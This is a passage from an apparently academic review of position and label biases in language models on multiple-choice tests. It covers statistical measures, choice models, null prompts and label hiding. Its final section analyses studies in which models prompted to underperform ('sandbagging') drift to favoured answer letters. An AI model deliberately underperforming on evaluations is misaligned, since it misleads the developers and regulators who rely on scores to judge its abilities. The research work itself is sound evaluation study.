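where P(i) is the share of runs in which the model chose option i. H is 0 if the choice never changes and 2 bits if the model chooses four options equally often. Unlike the flip rate, it distinguishes a single change from constant changes: an answer that differs in one run out of four has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The calculation must use content and not letters, because Y's letter never changes on the questions it doesn't know. Even then, entropy doesn't show where the answers go. With many random shuffles, X, Y and Z would all approach 2 bits on the questions they don't know.

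Every measure that pools slots over questions can miss a dependence on position, as Z shows. Z's choices depend on position as much as Y's do, but its preferences cancel across questions, so its skew is zero. The same-slot share, which Khan and colleagues also report, can detect this dependence. It is the share of pairs of rotations in which the model picks the same slot, and therefore different content. In Qwen3-0.6B it rose from 0.24 to 0.70 with compression.

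### One score for the slot and another for the content

The measures so far count answers. An explicit model of the choice can estimate the slot preference and the response to content as separate numbers. Suppose that slot r has a fixed score b_r, that the slot holding the correct item gets an additional d, and that the probability of choosing a slot is proportional to the exponential of its score. Write P(s|r) for the probability of choosing slot s when the correct item is at r. Then

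P(r|r) = e^(b_r + d) / Z_r, and P(s|r) = e^(b_s) / Z_r for every other slot s,

where Z_r is the sum of the exponentials over all slots, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If d is 0, the model ignores content. The differences between the b values are its position preference.

To isolate d, we take two slots, r and s, and compare the model's correct choices with its confusions between them:

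P(r|r) × P(s|s) / [P(s|r) × P(r|s)] = e^(b_r + d) × e^(b_s + d) / [e^(b_s) × e^(b_r)] = e^(2d).

Z_r and Z_s each occur once above and once below the line, so they cancel, and so do the slot preferences. Taking logarithms,

ln[ P(r|r)P(s|s) / (P(s|r)P(r|s)) ] = 2d.

A different arrangement of the same four probabilities cancels d and leaves the preference:

ln[ P(r|r)P(r|s) / (P(s|r)P(s|s)) ] = 2(b_r − b_s).

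Suppose slot A has a score of 1, the other slots have 0, and d is 1.5. With the correct item at A, the model chooses A 80.2% of the time and B 6.6%. With the correct item at B, it chooses A 29.5% of the time and B 48.7%. Its accuracy is therefore 31.5 points higher when the correct item is at A, even though d is the same in both cases. We can recover d from these percentages: (0.802 × 0.487) / (0.066 × 0.295) is about 20, and half the natural logarithm of 20 is about 1.5.

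Zheng and colleagues use a more general form of this model, in which the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter times the language model's belief in the option beside it. The version with b and d also assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. Real scores are not exact sums of a slot part and a content part, as the reversal tests in the first section showed.

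The larger problem is that the formula describes a single question, or questions that are all alike, while benchmarks mix easy and hard ones. X chooses the correct slot 55% of the time and each other slot 15%, which gives d = 1.3 for every pair of slots. Y never chooses B when the correct item is at A, so the formula divides by zero and d is infinite. If Y instead picked A 94% of the time and each other slot 2% on the questions it doesn't know, slots A and B would give d = 2.0, and B and C would give d = 3.5. X and both versions of Y know the same 40% of the answers, so the differences in d don't come from knowledge.

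Pooling distorts d even when there is no slot preference. If d is 0 on half the questions and 4 on the other half, the average is 2, but the pooled probabilities give 1.5. Conflicting values from different pairs of slots suggest that the questions differ from one another. But the values can also agree when the questions differ, as they do for X, which is a mixture of known answers and guesses.

It is safer to calculate d for each question from the letter probabilities and then look at how the values are distributed. The two orders should differ only in that the correct item and one wrong option swap places. The formula then gives the correct item's lead over that option.

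### The same model in human experiments

People show position preferences too. In a forced-choice experiment, a participant is given two or more stimuli and has to say which is which. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that such experiments can produce a position bias, also called interval bias. Psychologists have long used a model by R. Duncan Luce to separate this bias from the ability to tell stimuli apart. In *Mathematical Properties of the Biased Choice and Related Models*, Shiina (1998) calls it the Biased Choice Model and describes it as a common tool for analyzing tables of asymmetric confusions.

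Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, sets out its parts. Each response j has a bias β_j, and each pair of stimuli i and j has a similarity η_ij between 0 and 1, which is the same in both directions and equals 1 for a stimulus and itself. The probability of response j to stimulus i is

β_j η_ij / Σ β_k η_ik, summed over all responses k.

Here the "stimulus" is the slot that holds the correct item, and the "response" is the slot the model picks. Luce's formula becomes the one with b and d if β_j is proportional to e^(b_j) and every pair of different slots has similarity e^(−d). With four slots, both models have three free biases, but the general model is more flexible because it has six free similarities instead of a single d.

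Nosofsky applied the model to an experiment by Diana Kornbrot in which two people identified eight sounds by loudness, under neutral payoffs and under payoffs that encouraged certain responses. For one person, the bias values ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 under the neutral payoffs and from 0.07 to 3.87 under the biased payoffs. The estimated distance between the quietest and loudest sounds changed much less, from 2.89 to 3.60, as it should if the model separates bias from perception. But the good fit depended on the right assumption about similarity. Kornbrot's version, which assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, fitted poorly.

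The model also fails on some human data. It requires the product of the confusion probabilities around any loop of three stimuli to be the same in both directions, so P(B|A) × P(C|B) × P(A|C) must equal P(C|A) × P(B|C) × P(A|B). De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published tables and found systematic violations of this symmetry.

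Luce's model can fit a language model's answers perfectly and still mislead. The softened Model Y just picks slot A when it can't identify the right answer. It satisfies the loop condition, so Luce's model fits its pooled answers exactly. But the fit gives A a similarity of 0.13 to every other slot and gives the other slots a similarity of 0.03 to one another, as if A were harder to tell apart from the rest. Human experiments are less prone to this problem because they usually present each stimulus many times, while a benchmark uses many different questions a few times each.

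### How much of a result could be chance

The K answers to one question are not independent. Suppose Y answers 1,000 questions in four rotations and puts 70% of its 4,000 answers on A. The usual formula, which treats the answers as independent, gives that 70% a standard error of 0.7 points. The correct figure is 1.2 points, because Y picks A in all four rotations of each question it can't solve, but in only one rotation of each question it can. For X, the usual formula gives a standard error that is too large.

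Resampling whole questions avoids both mistakes. The experimenter draws N questions at random from the N in the test, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each question together, and recalculates the statistic. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Khan and L used this method to obtain an interval of 22.9% to 28.7% for Laya's flip rate of 25.8%. To compare two versions of a model, Khan and colleagues used the same draws for both, so that differences in question difficulty cancel out. These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. To draw conclusions about models in general, Ok and colleagues resampled whole models, keeping all of each model's results together.

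Resampling can't remove random variation between runs of the same prompt. Ok and colleagues ran three commercial models on 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in four rotations, and repeated one order.

| Model | Flip rate, four rotations | Answers that differ when the same order runs twice | Answers that differ between two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
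| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model that changed clearly more answers when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated in the same order. The other two models' flip rates are therefore not evidence that they are sensitive to order.

A permutation test within questions works better than resampling for testing whether a skew or a placement range is really zero. Both statistics are above zero in almost every draw, so a resampling interval will exclude zero even for a model with no preference. In the permutation test, the experimenter takes the contents the model chose for each question, reassigns them at random to the orders it saw, works out which slots they would have occupied, and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this many times shows what values to expect if the chosen contents have no connection with the slots.

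In the radiator question, Phi-3-mini chose heat, electrical, solar and light, each when it was at A. There are 24 ways to assign those four choices to the four orders, and only one puts all of them at A. One question can't establish a preference for A, but the same pattern on dozens of questions can. Reassigning the choices doesn't change which contents the model chose, so accuracy and the flip rate stay the same, and stable questions have no effect. Using the same-slot share as the statistic makes the test sensitive to a model like Z.

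Ok and colleagues used a more conservative test that treats each question's answers as one cluster. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found uneven slot choices in nearly two fifths of the 446 model-benchmark pairs, but none in the three commercial models.

The placement range needs particular care because it compares the highest of several noisy values with the lowest. If the slots' measured accuracies are independent and normally distributed, with equal true accuracies and equal standard errors, the average gap is a fixed multiple of the standard error for a given number of slots. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) gives the mathematics, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists the multiple as 2.06 for four values, 2.33 for five and 2.70 for seven. For the same standard error, a test with more options therefore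 has a larger range on average by chance alone.

Suppose a model with no position preference and a true accuracy of 55% answers 1,000 questions in their original order, and each of the four letters is the correct answer to 250 of them. The standard error of the measured accuracy at each letter is 3.1 points, so the best and worst letters will differ by about 6.5 points on average. This gap has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a gap of 10 points would not be surprising.

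Rotation makes the chance gap much smaller. It increases the number of questions at each letter from 250 to 1,000, and every letter gets the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel. For Model X, only the guesses still vary between letters, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and the average chance gap is 2.2 points. The ordinary standard error for 1,000 questions would suggest a gap of 3.2 points, because it still includes the differences in difficulty. When every letter has the same questions, the permutation test therefore estimates the chance gap better than the fixed multiples do.

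## Measuring the preference when content gives no guidance

On a real question, a model's choice depends on both the content of the options and any prior preference for a position or label. An experimenter can isolate that preference by making the options equally good. A model without one should then choose each of four options about a quarter of the time over many trials. If it keeps choosing the same slot or letter, the content can't be the reason, so the model must have a position or label preference.

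### Options with identical text

The most direct method is to give every option the same text. Khan and L did this with Laya, the small model that scores options without writing text. They assigned the letters to the slots at random, so that a preference for a letter would not be mistaken for a preference for a slot. They then averaged the probability Laya gave each slot and each letter.

| Options | Most favoured slot ÷ least favoured slot | Distance from even, slots | Distance from even, letters |
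|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The distances are total variation distances, as in the previous section. With 12 options, an even share would be 8.3%, but Laya gave its most favoured slot about 18% and its least favoured 4%. It also preferred some letters to others, and with three options its letter preference was about as strong as its slot preference.

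The jump at 12 options is probably partly due to how Laya turns scores into probabilities. Its standard settings divide the scores by 1.76 when there are three to five options, which evens out the probabilities, and by 0.5 when there are more than ten, which exaggerates the differences. If the test used these settings, the ratio of 4.9 for 12 options corresponds to a score difference of about 0.5 × ln 4.9 = 0.8, and the ratio of 1.4 for five options corresponds to about 1.76 × ln 1.4 = 0.6. These figures are rough because the ratios come from averaged probabilities, but they suggest that the underlying preference grows much less than the ratios do.

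Averaging can also hide a preference. Laya's developers noted in their code that the scores of five identical options spread by 3.59, far more than 0.6. This may be because the favoured slot varies with the wording of the prompt. Each prompt could then show a strong preference while the average looks almost even, so the spread within single prompts is worth reporting too.

The readout matters even more for models that write text. Suppose one slot has a score 0.1 higher than each of the other three. Sampling from the model's probabilities gives that slot 27% of the time. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it picks that slot every time, even though on a real question any option that led by more than 0.1 on content would beat it. The experimenter should therefore record probabilities or sample many answers.

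### Options without meaning

A model that writes freely may report four identical options as a mistake rather than choose one. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, used meaningless options instead. Their null prompt has no real question. It tells the model that it must choose one option, asks which it would pick, and lists random strings of letters. They sent 1,000 such prompts to each model and counted how often it chose each slot. Any preference for a particular string evens out if the strings change from prompt to prompt. Zihao Zhao and colleagues used a similar idea in 2021 to estimate GPT-3's preferences from inputs such as "N/A".

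With four options, GPT-3.5-turbo, the LLaMA 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first slot most often. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, preferred the last. With five options, GPT-3.5-turbo's preference moved from the start of the list towards the end. A preference measured with one number of options may therefore not hold with another.

SCOPE uses these counts to decide where to put the correct answers in a real test. If p_r is the share of null prompts on which the model chose slot r, SCOPE puts the correct answer in slot r with probability

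q_r = (1/p_r) / Σ (1/p_s), summed over all slots s.

A model that ignores content and chooses slots at the rates p_r is then right with probability

Σ p_r q_r = K / Σ (1/p_s),

which is never more than 1/K. Suppose the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. SCOPE puts 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the correct answers in those slots, and a model that guesses by position scores 19.2%.

This only limits how much models can gain from luck, although Jeong and colleagues present it as a way to equalise that gain. In their MMLU test, the expected score from position alone ranged from 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Two models with equal knowledge could therefore get different scores. Spreading the correct answers evenly over the slots gives every model that guesses by position a score of exactly 1/K, whatever its preference, and requires no null prompts.

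### Cancelling the content of real questions

Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior from real questions, with a method they call PriDe. It relies on their formula from the previous section, which multiplies the prior for a letter by the model's belief in the option beside it. Over a full set of rotations, every letter stands beside every option once. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so for each letter i, averaging over the rotations gives

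average of ln P(i) = ln prior(i) + average of ln belief over all options − a constant.

The last two terms are the same for every letter, so any difference between letters comes from the prior. To recover the prior without using the answer key, the experimenter averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations, takes the exponential of each average, and divides each result by the sum of the results.

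Suppose a question has three options, and the model's beliefs in them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its prior is 0.5 for position A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

| Order of the options | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **PriDe's estimate of the prior** | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0.20** |
| Plain average of the three rows | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

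The letter probabilities change completely from order to order, yet PriDe recovers the prior exactly. The plain average comes close but understates the preference.

PriDe runs the rotations on a small share of the questions and uses their average prior for the rest. With a 5% share, for example, 1,000 four-option questions take 1,150 runs instead of 1,000. Zheng and colleagues obtained stable estimates with 2% to 20% of the questions. GPT-3.5-turbo did not return its probabilities, so they approximated them by sampling 100 answers to each prompt. On an easy question, some letters may never appear among the 100. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the experimenter has to add a small amount to every count.

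The method assumes that the model's belief in an option doesn't depend on the order of the options, and that its prior doesn't depend on which option is in which position. The reversal tests in the first section showed that at least one of these assumptions fails for real models. Zheng and colleagues also note that the prior they estimate includes both letter and slot preferences.

### Whether the preference carries over to real questions

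A prior measured this way is useful for evaluation only if it predicts what the model does on other real questions. PriDe's estimate does this well. Ok and colleagues found that flipping answers lean towards the letters favoured by a prior estimated from other questions. To compare the prior with the share of flipping answers on each letter, they subtracted the even share from both and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. A cosine of 1 means that both lean towards the same letters in the same proportions, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

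For example, suppose the prior is 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, and the flipping answers fall 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% on the same letters. Subtracting 25 points from each gives (15, 0, −5, −10) and (20, 5, −10, −15), which have a cosine of 0.98. Across the four-option tests, the median cosine was 0.87. When Ok and colleagues assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters, the median fell to −0.10, so the method of comparison doesn't produce the agreement by itself. The cosine measures only the direction of the lean, not its size, so a weak prior can have a cosine of 1 with a strong lean.

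This prior came from real questions, so the result doesn't show that a prior measured with identical options or null prompts would predict as well. The evidence from Laya on identical options is mixed. Khan and L also ran 270 real 12-option questions in 24 random orders, on the released model and several retrained versions. They measured how much accuracy varied with the correct answer's position after adjusting for question difficulty.

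| Version of Laya | Slot ratio with identical options | Range of accuracy over slots, real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 4.9 | 10.1 points |
| Developers' own retrained version | 2.7 | 5.1 points |
| Retrained with shuffled options | 2.2 | 1.4 points (not detectable) |
| Retrained without shuffling | 1.4 | 4.5 points |
| Retrained with the parallel layout | 1.2 | 0.0 points |

The two measures mostly rise and fall together. But the version trained on shuffled options had a stronger preference on identical options than the version trained without shuffling, and only the unshuffled version had a detectable slot effect on real questions. Some of this may come from the score scaling, which Laya's training program refits each time. The shuffled training may also have taught the model to rely on content whenever the options differ, so that its position preference shows only when they are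 identical.

The evidence for null prompts is weaker still. Jeong and colleagues report that moving the correct answers to disfavoured slots cut Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU from 67.0% to 53.3%. Accuracy also fell by 6.1 points for LLaMA 3 8B, 3.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The position of the correct answer therefore strongly affected Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy, but the disfavoured slots were those each model had chosen least often on real questions, so the experiment did not test null prompts.

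SCOPE's main experiment placed the answers according to the null prompts. In the original arrangement, Claude 3 Haiku was right in at least three of five runs on 348 of 500 MMLU questions. If it guessed evenly across positions on the questions it couldn't answer, it knew about 297 and guessed about 51 correctly. Under SCOPE's placement, if it guessed by its null-prompt preferences instead, it would be right on only 3.4% of the unknown questions, for a total of about 304. It got 341. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an even stronger preference under null prompts, improved from 393 to 428.

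This comparison is confounded because SCOPE also hides the labels and tends to move the most similar wrong option away from the correct one. When Jeong and colleagues used only the answer placement or only moved the similar option, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far lower on their measure of consistent correct answers than with both changes or neither. The reason is unclear, and the experiment needs repeating. Its current results give no evidence that null prompts predict where these models guess.

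One explanation is that a null prompt is an unusual input, and the model responds to it differently than to a real question. A model asked to pick a random string may follow a learned habit for arbitrary choices that it doesn't use when answering an exam question. Ok and colleagues note that in text classification, corrections estimated from inputs without content can make results worse. Null prompts also can't reveal effects that depend on which options are next to each other. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, chose the wrong option most similar to the correct one 43.6% of the time when the two were adjacent and 33.4% of the time when they were apart.

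Estimating the prior from real questions is better for predicting errors on a benchmark. Identical options are more useful for finding out what kind of preference a model has, because the experimenter can change the letters and slots without affecting which answer is right.

### Separating the letter from the slot

In most tests, the letters run in order down the page, so each slot always has the same letter. Suppose slot r adds s_r to an option's score and its letter adds l_r. The answers then depend only on the sum s_r + l_r. We could add 1 to s_r and subtract 1 from l_r without changing any answer, so no amount of data from such a test can separate the two effects.

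The system in *PageRecall* chose D on 22 of 50 questions. It later received each question again with the option texts reversed and then rotated. These runs show whether the system keeps choosing the same text when that text moves. But the letters stayed in place, so D was the last option in every run, and the results can't separate a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last position.

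The test also has to swap the letters, because the usual order, A then B, can't separate a preference for the first slot from a preference for the letter A. Suppose a model sees two identical options and picks the first one 70% of the time when the labels are A, B and 40% of the time when they are B, A. On average, it picks the first slot 55% of the time and the letter A 65% of the time (70% in the first arrangement and 60% in the second). The model has a mild preference for the first slot and a stronger one for the letter A.

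The same approach works on real questions. With four options, four prompts are enough:

| Prompt | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Last slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: option 1 | B: option 2 | C: option 3 | D: option 4 |
| 2 | C: option 2 | D: option 1 | A: option 4 | B: option 3 |
| 3 | D: option 3 | C: option 4 | B: option 1 | A: option 2 |
| 4 | B: option 4 | A: option 3 | D: option 2 | C: option 1 |

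Every option appears once in every slot and once with every letter, and every letter appears once in every slot. This arrangement is called a Graeco-Latin square. Over the four runs, a model that always picks the first slot answers A, C, D, B. A model that always picks the letter A chooses options 1, 4, 2 and 3, each from a different slot. A model that always picks option 1 answers A, D, B, C. The design takes no more runs than ordinary rotation.

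Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters at random for GPT-3.5-turbo. RStd went from 5.5 to 5.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC-Challenge. Shuffling breaks the link between a letter and its slot, so the remaining unevenness must come from the letters. The unusual letter order also lowered accuracy, from 67.2% to 63.9% on MMLU and from 84.3% to 80.3% on ARC-Challenge, so the test measures the model under slightly abnormal conditions.

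Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, Laya had a slot preference nearly twice as strong as its letter preference when given five or 12 identical options. The parallel layout, which treats the options as unordered, almost removed the slot preference but left a letter preference of 0.062 with 12 options. The two preferences can therefore exist separately in one model, and a result about which is stronger applies only to the models tested.

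### Hiding the labels

Another approach is to remove the labels or make them all the same. SCOPE puts an identical dash before each option, so the label carries no information about the slot. Replacing A, B, C and D with 1, 2, 3 and 4 still identifies each slot, because the numbers also run in order. When Zheng and colleagues tried other ordered labels with GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd ranged from 3.8 with numbers to 8.1 with letters in brackets.

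With the labels removed, GPT-3.5-turbo's RStd fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 0.6 on ARC-Challenge, while its accuracy hardly changed. This is the main evidence for Zheng and colleagues' view that the letters cause most of the preference. But without labels, GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option instead of answering with a letter, so the readout changed too. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

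The results for open models were less consistent. Zheng and colleagues removed the labels and compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. A clear slot preference remained in llama-30B and falcon-40B, and the unevenness across slots rose slightly in llama-2-70B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter and slot preferences can partly cancel each other, so removing the labels can expose the slot preference.

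Answers are also harder to score without labels, which may explain a puzzling result in *SCOPE*. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% on MMLU in the ordinary format, 67.1% with the labels hidden and 64.6% with the options shuffled. With both changes, it scored 23.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The other three models fell to between 23.2% and 26.4%, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had scored 84.9% in the ordinary format. Jeong and colleagues conclude that label and position preferences inflated the original scores and that the low scores reflect the models' actual knowledge.

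Position preference can't account for Gemini 1.5 Flash's score of 84.9%. In the ordinary format, the model spread its choices so evenly that no slot can have received more than about 26% of them. A model that chose slots at those rates without regard to content would score at most about 26% on average, wherever the correct answers were.

A scoring fault would explain the pattern better. Suppose the program shuffled the options but compared the model's choice with the original slot of the correct answer. A random shuffle puts the correct answer back in its original slot a quarter of the time, so every model would score about 25%, even one that answered every question correctly. When the options had labels, the program might have updated the correct letter and avoided the fault.

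Jeong and colleagues' main experiment supports this explanation. They also hid the labels and moved the correct answers in that experiment, and Claude 3 Haiku answered 341 of 500 questions (68%) correctly. Their code is public, so others can check how it scored the 23.8% condition. The simplest safeguard in any test without labels is to compare the text of the chosen option with the text of the correct one. Running the scoring program on a set of perfect answers, which should score 100% in every condition, would also expose the fault.

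Hiding the labels can even strengthen a preference for a slot. A model that writes its own multiple-choice question can put the correct answer anywhere, so its placement also reveals a preference. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* compares ten models writing questions on school subjects with and without labels. The odds that the correct answer came first were 1.76 times as high without labels. DeepSeek-Reasoner put it first in 28.5% of its labelled questions and 55.2% of its unlabelled ones. The increase was significant for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which put the correct answer first about 11% of the time in both formats and third in 48.5% of its unlabelled questions.

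Writing a question is a different task from answering one. A model may write the correct answer before inventing the wrong options, and a list of letters may make it less likely to do so. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, but it means that an experimenter who hides the labels still has to test for a slot preference.

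## A worked case: a model told to answer badly

A model's position preference can also depend on its instructions. Developers and regulators use test scores to judge what a model can do, and those scores are misleading if the model deliberately scores below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, asked how small models underperform when a prompt tells them to. A model could work out the right answer and choose another, or it could default to a favoured answer position and miss the right answer mostly by accident.

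### Avoiding the answer or drifting to a slot

Psychologists face a similar problem with people who exaggerate an impairment. On a forced-choice test, someone who really can't answer scores at chance. To score well below chance, a person has to know the right answers and avoid them. Cacioli applied this logic to 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, so chance is 10%. The models were Llama-3-8B from Meta, Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba and Phi-3.5-mini from Microsoft. They always gave their most probable answer, without reasoning first.

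Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data. The plan required accuracy significantly below 10% in at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject. None fell below 10%, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. When a different prompt asked for the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy on economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%, so both could avoid right answers with that prompt.

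Llama did change its behaviour when told to underperform. In the four subjects, only 26% to 51% of its answers matched those it gave when asked to do its best, and the new answers were concentrated on E (31.8%) and F (26.1%). On physics questions with the correct answer at E, its accuracy was 32.7 percentage points higher when told to underperform than when answering honestly.

This looks like drift, but each question's options were always in the same order. The wrong options at E and F might have been unusually likely picks for a model told to answer badly. Only reordering the options could show whether the model would keep choosing those letters or keep choosing the same text.

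### The same questions with the options rotated

In the follow-up, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the same three models the same 2,000 questions under four conditions, for a total of 24,000 answers:

| | Original order | Rotated order |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer honestly | 2,000 answers per model | 2,000 answers per model |
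| Told to underperform | 2,000 answers per model | 2,000 answers per model |

For each question, a program rotated the options by a random one to nine places, so no option stayed in its original slot. The letters stayed in order down the page. Every model saw the same rotation under both instructions.

This was also preregistered, and a model had to pass two checks before Cacioli analysed its rotated answers. Telling it to underperform had to lower its accuracy significantly and by at least five points, and its answers had to become concentrated on fewer letters. Cacioli measured concentration by dividing the entropy of the answer letters by its maximum. The result is 1 for an even spread and 0 if every answer is the same letter, and it had to be below 0.90.

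| Model | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, underperforming | Entropy, honest | Entropy, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.0% | 21.7% | 0.972 | 0.681 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.1% | 43.8% | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.0% | 40.5% | 0.988 | 0.983 |

Only Llama passed. Its underperforming answers were now even more concentrated than in the pilot, with 51.2% on E.

If Llama had been choosing options for their text, rotation would have moved every answer that was at E to another slot. Each of the other answers, 48.8% of the total, would have had a one in nine chance of landing at E, so E's share would have fallen to 48.8 / 9 = 5.4%. The same calculation gives the other entries in the third column.

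| Letter | Original order | After rotation, if answers followed the text | After rotation, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 51.2% | 5.4% | 49.9% |
| F | 17.2% | 9.2% | 17.5% |
| G | 12.1% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Other seven together | 19.5% | 75.6% | 19.8% |

The total variation distance between the observed shares under the two orders was 0.025. Two independent sets of 2,000 answers drawn from the same shares would differ by about 0.03 on average, so rotation had no detectable effect on the overall distribution, and tempting text at E can't explain the pilot's result.

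Cacioli emphasises how stable the distribution was, with a correlation of 0.9994 between the two orders, but stability alone would not show a position preference. If correct answers are spread evenly over ten slots, a model that always finds them puts about 10% of its answers on each letter both before and after rotation. Its distribution is as stable as Llama's, even though it responds only to content. Llama differs because its answers were concentrated on certain letters and stayed concentrated on the same letters when the text moved.

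For the same reason, overall accuracy is weak evidence here. Rotation changed the three models' honest accuracy by at most 0.65 points, which Cacioli takes as a sign that honest performance is stable. But random rotation keeps the correct answers spread across all the slots, so the accuracy of Model Y from the first section would also be stable. The high entropy of the honest answers is better evidence that no single slot dominated.

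Accuracy on MMLU-Pro is not always this stable. *All Biases Come Disguised* (2026) tested 13 open models on it, moving every correct answer to one slot at a time. Many of the models did best in the original order and lost substantial accuracy when the answers moved. The prompts included solved examples, whose correct answers also moved, while Cacioli's models saw no examples. The two studies therefore differ in their prompts as well as in how they moved the answers.

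### Why the preregistered test failed

Cacioli's main test compared the answers Llama gave to each question, when told to underperform, before and after rotation. An answer counted as following position if the model chose the same letter both times, and as following content if it chose the same text. Under the plan, a position strategy would be confirmed if Llama chose the same letter on more than 50% of questions, if that rate exceeded the same-text rate by at least 30 percentage points, and if at least one of its two most common letters stayed the same.

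| Llama's second answer | Questions | Share | Expected from independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same letter | 746 | 37.3% | 31% |
| Same text | 393 | 19.7% | 8% |
| Neither | 861 | 43.0% | 62% |

E and F were the most common letters in both orders, but the results did not meet the other two conditions. They did not meet the criteria for following content either, so the registered outcome was "ambiguous".

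The last column shows what would happen if Llama picked its letter afresh each time, in the proportions it used overall. To get the chance of the same letter twice, we multiply each letter's two shares and add the products:

0.512 × 0.499 + 0.172 × 0.175 + 0.121 × 0.128 + (about 0.006 for the other seven) = 0.31.

A model with exactly Llama's preference and no response to content could therefore score 31% and fail the test. If its answers were drawn independently, it would need to put about 70% of them on one letter to reach 50%. Cacioli's chart compares the 37.3% with a chance rate of 10%, which is right for an even spread of letters but too low for Llama's uneven one.

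The aggregate shares put almost no limit on the same-letter rate. With the shares in the table, the rate could be anything from about 1%, if nearly every question answered E in one order got a different letter in the other, to 97.5%, if the model changed as few letters as the two distributions allow. The aggregate test therefore shows whether the model favours the same letters over the whole test, but not whether it repeats its letter on a particular question, which the question-level test measures.

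Llama always gave its most probable answer, so its choices were not random draws. But moving the options changes the whole input, and a small change can make the model switch its answer from E to F or G. The 43% of answers that followed neither letter nor text support this explanation. After rotation, 34.5% of them were on E, 21.9% on F and 19.0% on G. If the draws were independent, about 35%, 21% and 16% of the answers that changed letter would be on E, F and G.

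The same-text rate, 19.7%, is more surprising. If the letter after rotation were independent of the one before, and the other 69% of answers were divided evenly among the nine possible shifts, only about 7.7% (0.69 / 9) would keep the same text, because only one shift does. The observed rate is about two and a half times that. Content therefore influenced more answers than a pure position strategy would allow, even though the aggregate distribution did not show it.

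Suppose Llama chose the same text each time on some questions and drew a letter afresh on all the others. To match the 19.7%, it would have to choose by text on about 14% of questions, which would give a same-letter rate of about 33%. The observed rate is about four points higher, so Llama probably also favoured particular letters on some questions. The real model may not divide its questions this neatly, but the example shows that even a mostly positional strategy can fall well short of the 50% threshold.

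The ambiguous result triggered another planned test. Cacioli sampled five answers from Llama to each question in each order, at a temperature of 0.7, and took the most common. That answer had the same letter in both orders on 18.1% of questions and the same text on 17.2%, and the registered outcome was "mechanism unclear". E and F were still the most common letters, and the distributions had a correlation of 0.9988.

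Cacioli concludes that the preference survived the random sampling. It kept its direction but probably weakened. The same-letter rate of 18.1% is well below the 31% expected from the earlier shares, which suggests that the sampled answers were more evenly spread. The correlation between the two orders would not show this weakening. If every letter's share moved halfway towards 10%, E's share would fall from about 51% to 31%, but the correlation would stay exactly the same.

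Cacioli recommends that future studies use an aggregate test as the main one and the question-level test as support. The aggregate analyses were in the original plan, so they were not chosen because the question-level test failed, but Cacioli gave them priority only after that test failed. It may be better to work out what each explanation predicts before setting a threshold. A question-level test with baselines of 31% and 7.7% would have detected both the preference for certain letters and the response to content.

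### What remained of the response to content

The accuracy at each slot also shows both effects. In the rotated order, when Llama was told to underperform, its accuracy was 4.3% with the correct answer at A and 72.1% with it at E, almost twice its honest accuracy of 38.0%.

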